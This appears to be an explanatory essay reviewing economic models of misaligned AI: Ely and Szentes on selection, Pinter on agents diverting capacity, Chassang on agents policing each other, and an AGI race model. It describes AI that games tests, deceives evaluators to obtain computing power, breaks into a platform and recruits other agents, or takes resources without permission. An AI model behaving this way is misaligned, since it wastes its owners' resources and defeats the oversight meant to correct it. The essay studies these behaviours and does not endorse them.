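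In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object to comparing AI development with natural selection. They were answering Dan Hendrycks, whose argument had prompted Cowen's request for a model, but their objection also applies here. They compare AI development instead to domestication, in which people choose which animals reproduce and can select for docility. They argue that even ruthless competition between companies need not favour selfish AI, because the companies select with foresight. They add that engineers often redesign AI systems in large leaps, while natural selection works mostly through small changes. They accept that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

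In Ely and Szentes's model, firms always decide which machines to buy and how much electricity to give them, so people do the selecting, as in domestication. But people fail to select for the trait they want because they can't see it, whereas a dog breeder can usually tell which puppies bite.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, drops the assumption of small random errors. In his model, AI systems design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each line of successors gets. If deceiving human evaluators gets an AI more computing power than its ability alone would, selection favours both deception and ability. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests rather than human judgment. He also finds that successful designs need not become more common unless AI systems have some chance of producing faithful copies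 of themselves, so selection may be weaker than Ely and Szentes assume.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) looks at how accurately people can reward AI systems that benefit them. Below a minimum accuracy, selection favours no alignment. Requiring a minimum accuracy is less demanding than requiring the perfect transparency in Ely and Szentes's theorem. Domestication is thus a good reply where people can check what an AI system does, but a weaker one where they have to trust the system's own account of its behaviour.

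### An agent that diverts capacity

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements studies AI that doesn't copy itself. Each firm hands its AI capacity to an agent, which does some useful work and diverts the rest to a task nobody authorised. For example, a coding agent might spend computing power on passing tests without writing software that works. The agent chooses how much to divert, b, to maximise

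m(X) Π(A − b) + f(b).

The terms have the following meanings:

- A is the firm's total AI capacity, so A − b is the amount left for useful work.
- Π(A − b) is the firm's profit at current market prices.
- f(b) is the proxy score, the agent's reward for the unauthorised task. The owner does not value it, and each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to it.
- X is the total diversion by all agents in the economy.
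- m(X) is the fraction of income that people expect to keep. Diversion raises the probability of a common loss, an event that destroys part of everyone's income, so m falls as X rises.

Each agent is too small to affect prices or the common risk, so it treats m as fixed. Write Π′ and f′ for the amounts that one more unit of capacity adds to profit and to the proxy score. Diverting that unit costs the agent mΠ′(A − b) and earns it f′(b). At the best choice, the derivative of the objective with respect to b is zero:

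−m Π′(A − b) + f′(b) = 0, or m Π′(A − b) = f′(b).

As an illustration with invented numbers, let A = 1, let marginal profit be 0.5(1 − b)^(−1/2), and let f′(b) = 0.2/(0.1 + b). If people expect to keep all their income, m is 1 and the condition becomes

0.5 / √(1 − b) = 0.2 / (0.1 + b).

The solution is b ≈ 0.25, so the agent diverts about 25% of its capacity. If m falls to 0.7, the agent earns less from useful work and diverts about 36%.

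An agent can also have a misaligned objective without acting on it. If the 0.2 in the illustration were 0.05 or less and m were 1, the agent would lose at least as much as it gained by diverting even the first unit, so it would do only useful work.

### Why prices restrain the agent, and why they may fail

When agents divert more capacity, less is left for firms' workers to use, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining capacity more profitable, which gives each agent a reason to divert less than it otherwise would, an effect Pinter calls price discipline.

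The marginal profit in the illustration already includes this change in wages. Assuming that 1% more labour raises output by 0.4%, a fall in m to 0.7 would have raised diversion to 38% rather than 36% if wages had stayed where they were when m was 1. Price discipline therefore prevents about a sixth of the increase.

Prices have this effect only because the agent's objective includes the owner's profit. An agent that valued only the proxy score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages. Pinter therefore shows how markets might restrain an agent that is already partly aligned.

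The common risk works against price discipline. When agents divert more, a common loss becomes more likely, and people expect to keep less of their income. Useful work counts for less in the agents' objective as a result, so they divert still more. For example, 36% diversion is consistent with an m (the share of income people expect to keep) of 0.7 if that much diversion creates a 60% chance of losing half of all income. The risk in this model depends on how much the agents divert, whereas Jones sets the yearly risk in advance.

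This feedback arises because the agent keeps its proxy score even if the economy suffers a loss. A coding agent gets credit for passing a test today, whatever happens to the firm's income later. If a loss reduced the score by the same proportion as income, the feedback would disappear, although diversion could remain.

If the feedback is strong enough, the same economy can have more than one equilibrium. Pinter gives an example in which a common loss destroys 99% of income. The last two columns follow from the values in that example.

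| Diverted capacity | Chance of a common loss | Income people expect to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% |

In each row, the agents' expectations are self-fulfilling. If agents expect little diversion, useful work is worth doing and they divert little. If they expect a lot, useful work is hardly worth doing and they divert most of their capacity. The outcome in the middle row is fragile, because a small error in expectations would push the economy towards one of the others.

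The good equilibrium would also disappear if the agents' weight on the proxy score rose by about 18%, leaving only an equilibrium with high diversion. Until then, diversion might rise slowly enough to look harmless, so a lack of visible harm would be weak evidence that markets had the problem under control.

### Too much AI capacity, or too little

Owners decide how much AI capacity to install by comparing its cost with its expected profit. They expect their own agent to divert some of the capacity, but ignore how their decision affects wages and the risk everyone shares. In a one-sector economy, they therefore normally install too much. When all firms expand together, wages rise, useful AI becomes less profitable, and agents divert more, which raises the shared risk. In one of Pinter's examples, firms install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people.

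With two sectors, firms may install too little AI in one of them. Suppose people want products that combine software with devices, and most of the diversion occurs in software. If device makers install more AI, software becomes scarce relative to devices, so its price rises and software agents shift some capacity back to useful work. In Pinter's example, that shift more than offsets the extra diversion in the device sector.

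A government that taxed AI capacity would therefore have to choose the sector carefully. In the example, a small tax on the sector with heavy diversion makes people better off, and a tax on the other sector makes them worse off. A small equal tax on both helps in all 27 versions of the example that Pinter tried. The case for adding capacity holds only if software and devices are poor enough substitutes for each other.

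Spending more on checking the agents' work does not always help either. Better checking leads to more useful work, which raises wages and thereby weakens price discipline. But under the model's conditions, people gain if firms pay for a little more checking by installing slightly less capacity.

Pinter also connects the model to the older work on automation. In one example, the share of tasks that need workers falls from 65% to 55% while AI capacity stays the same. Output rises by about 5% and wages fall by about 11%, much as economists would expect from AI without aims. Diversion also falls, from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity, because useful AI can now do more valuable work. So automation could both hurt workers and reduce misaligned behaviour, although firms might respond by installing more AI, which could raise diversion again.

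### Asking language models for the numbers

To estimate the size of these effects, Pinter asked four language models to imagine 10,000 software firms over one year. Each model gave three assessments. Their central estimates were that agents would divert 1% to 6.5% of capacity if there were no common risk, and that if agents diverted 10%, there would be a 0.5% to 2.5% chance of a common loss, in which people would lose 10% to 20% of their income.

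With these values, the economy has a single equilibrium in all twelve cases. Agents divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3%. The feedback from common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

This is weak evidence that markets would restrain misaligned AI. The low diversion in the results mostly reflects the language models' answers, which were not measurements. The models' agreement adds little, since developers train them on much of the same text. Pinter could not verify the models' exact versions or settings. He also chose several other important values himself, including how quickly the proxy reward falls.

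The less optimistic answers also lead to very different results. Of the 36 scenarios the models supplied, one implies about a 68% chance of a common loss and another about 83%. Pinter could also produce three equilibria by combining values from within the ranges that one model gave. Better evidence would come from firms' records of how much computing power their agents misuse, and whether they misuse less of it when useful work becomes more profitable.

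### Why the two models reach different conclusions

Ely and Szentes conclude that markets can't contain even a tiny fault unless buyers understand AI perfectly. Pinter finds that markets can limit a known fault even when owners can't control their agents directly. Their conclusions differ mostly because they make different assumptions about what diverted resources become.

In Pinter's main model, capacity spent on gaming a test produces only a test score. The agent's objective stays the same, and the number of agents doesn't depend on how much capacity they divert. In Ely and Szentes's model, diverted output becomes more machines with the same fault, so a small loss in one generation becomes a larger one in the next.

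Prices also affect different decisions in the two models. Pinter's agents respond to prices because profit is part of their objective. Ely and Szentes's software ignores prices, so prices can influence only the firms that supply the electricity, and those firms must first find out which machines are faulty.

The models are compatible if they describe different periods. Pinter's reasoning may be a good guide over a year or two, with agents whose objectives developers have fixed. Ely and Szentes's reasoning becomes more relevant over many generations of AI systems that shape their successors. The evidence so far falls between these cases. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) examines reports on the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The agents used a message board to spread techniques and goals and to recruit others, but the reports do not suggest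 that they made full copies of themselves.

Chassang asks what would happen if people had no control over production and AI agents had to police each other. In this model, AI farmers grow hops or barley and have to trade to make beer. Each farmer sends some beer to people and invests the rest in expansion, so farmers who share less take over more farms. Other farmers can resist this by refusing to trade with those who don't share.

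Chassang tested several rules in simulations with 100 farms, each run by a language model. When farmers started with only a rule to share at least half of their beer, more selfish farmers soon replaced them, and people received an average of 2,371 units over 100 rounds. The best rule required farmers to refuse selfish partners when sharing was common and to be less strict when it was rare. People received 4,334 units under this rule, but sharing still declined over time. This approach, too, depends on transparency, because farmers must be able to read each other's principles.

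*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a separate problem, competition between AI developers. In the model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. The AI has no objective of its own, and the chance of catastrophe depends on how much the companies spend on safety. When more companies join the race, each spends a larger share on speed, and the risk rises. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

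These results don't settle whether a concentrated AI industry would be safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues favour fewer developers in some circumstances, but Chassang's farmers can restrain each other only if production is spread among many agents. In an extension of Pinter's model, one controller directs the AI of many firms. This can reduce diversion, because the controller takes more of the common risk into account, or increase it, because the controller notices that diversion lowers wages.

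### Agents that respect property

In both Ely and Szentes's model and Pinter's, AI chooses what to do with its owner's resources, which is the first entry point for a goal. The AI owns nothing in either model, although Ely and Szentes's machines can end up absorbing everything the economy produces. Neither model includes AI that breaks property rules to gain more resources or avoid being switched off.

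In Ely and Szentes's model, transparency protects people because the owner of a faulty machine leaves it unplugged. If the machine could take electricity without permission, even perfect information about the fault would be useless, because people would have no power to act on it. The machine would go on making 1.1 copies of itself even if nobody would buy them.

Pinter's agents misuse the capacity they receive, but they can't get more than their owners install. A common loss destroys income without transferring any of it to them. If an agent could take computing power from other firms, using it for the proxy task would cost its own firm nothing, so price discipline would not limit how much it took. A tax on AI capacity would also do little, because it works by giving owners a reason to install less, and owners would no longer determine how much capacity the agents had.
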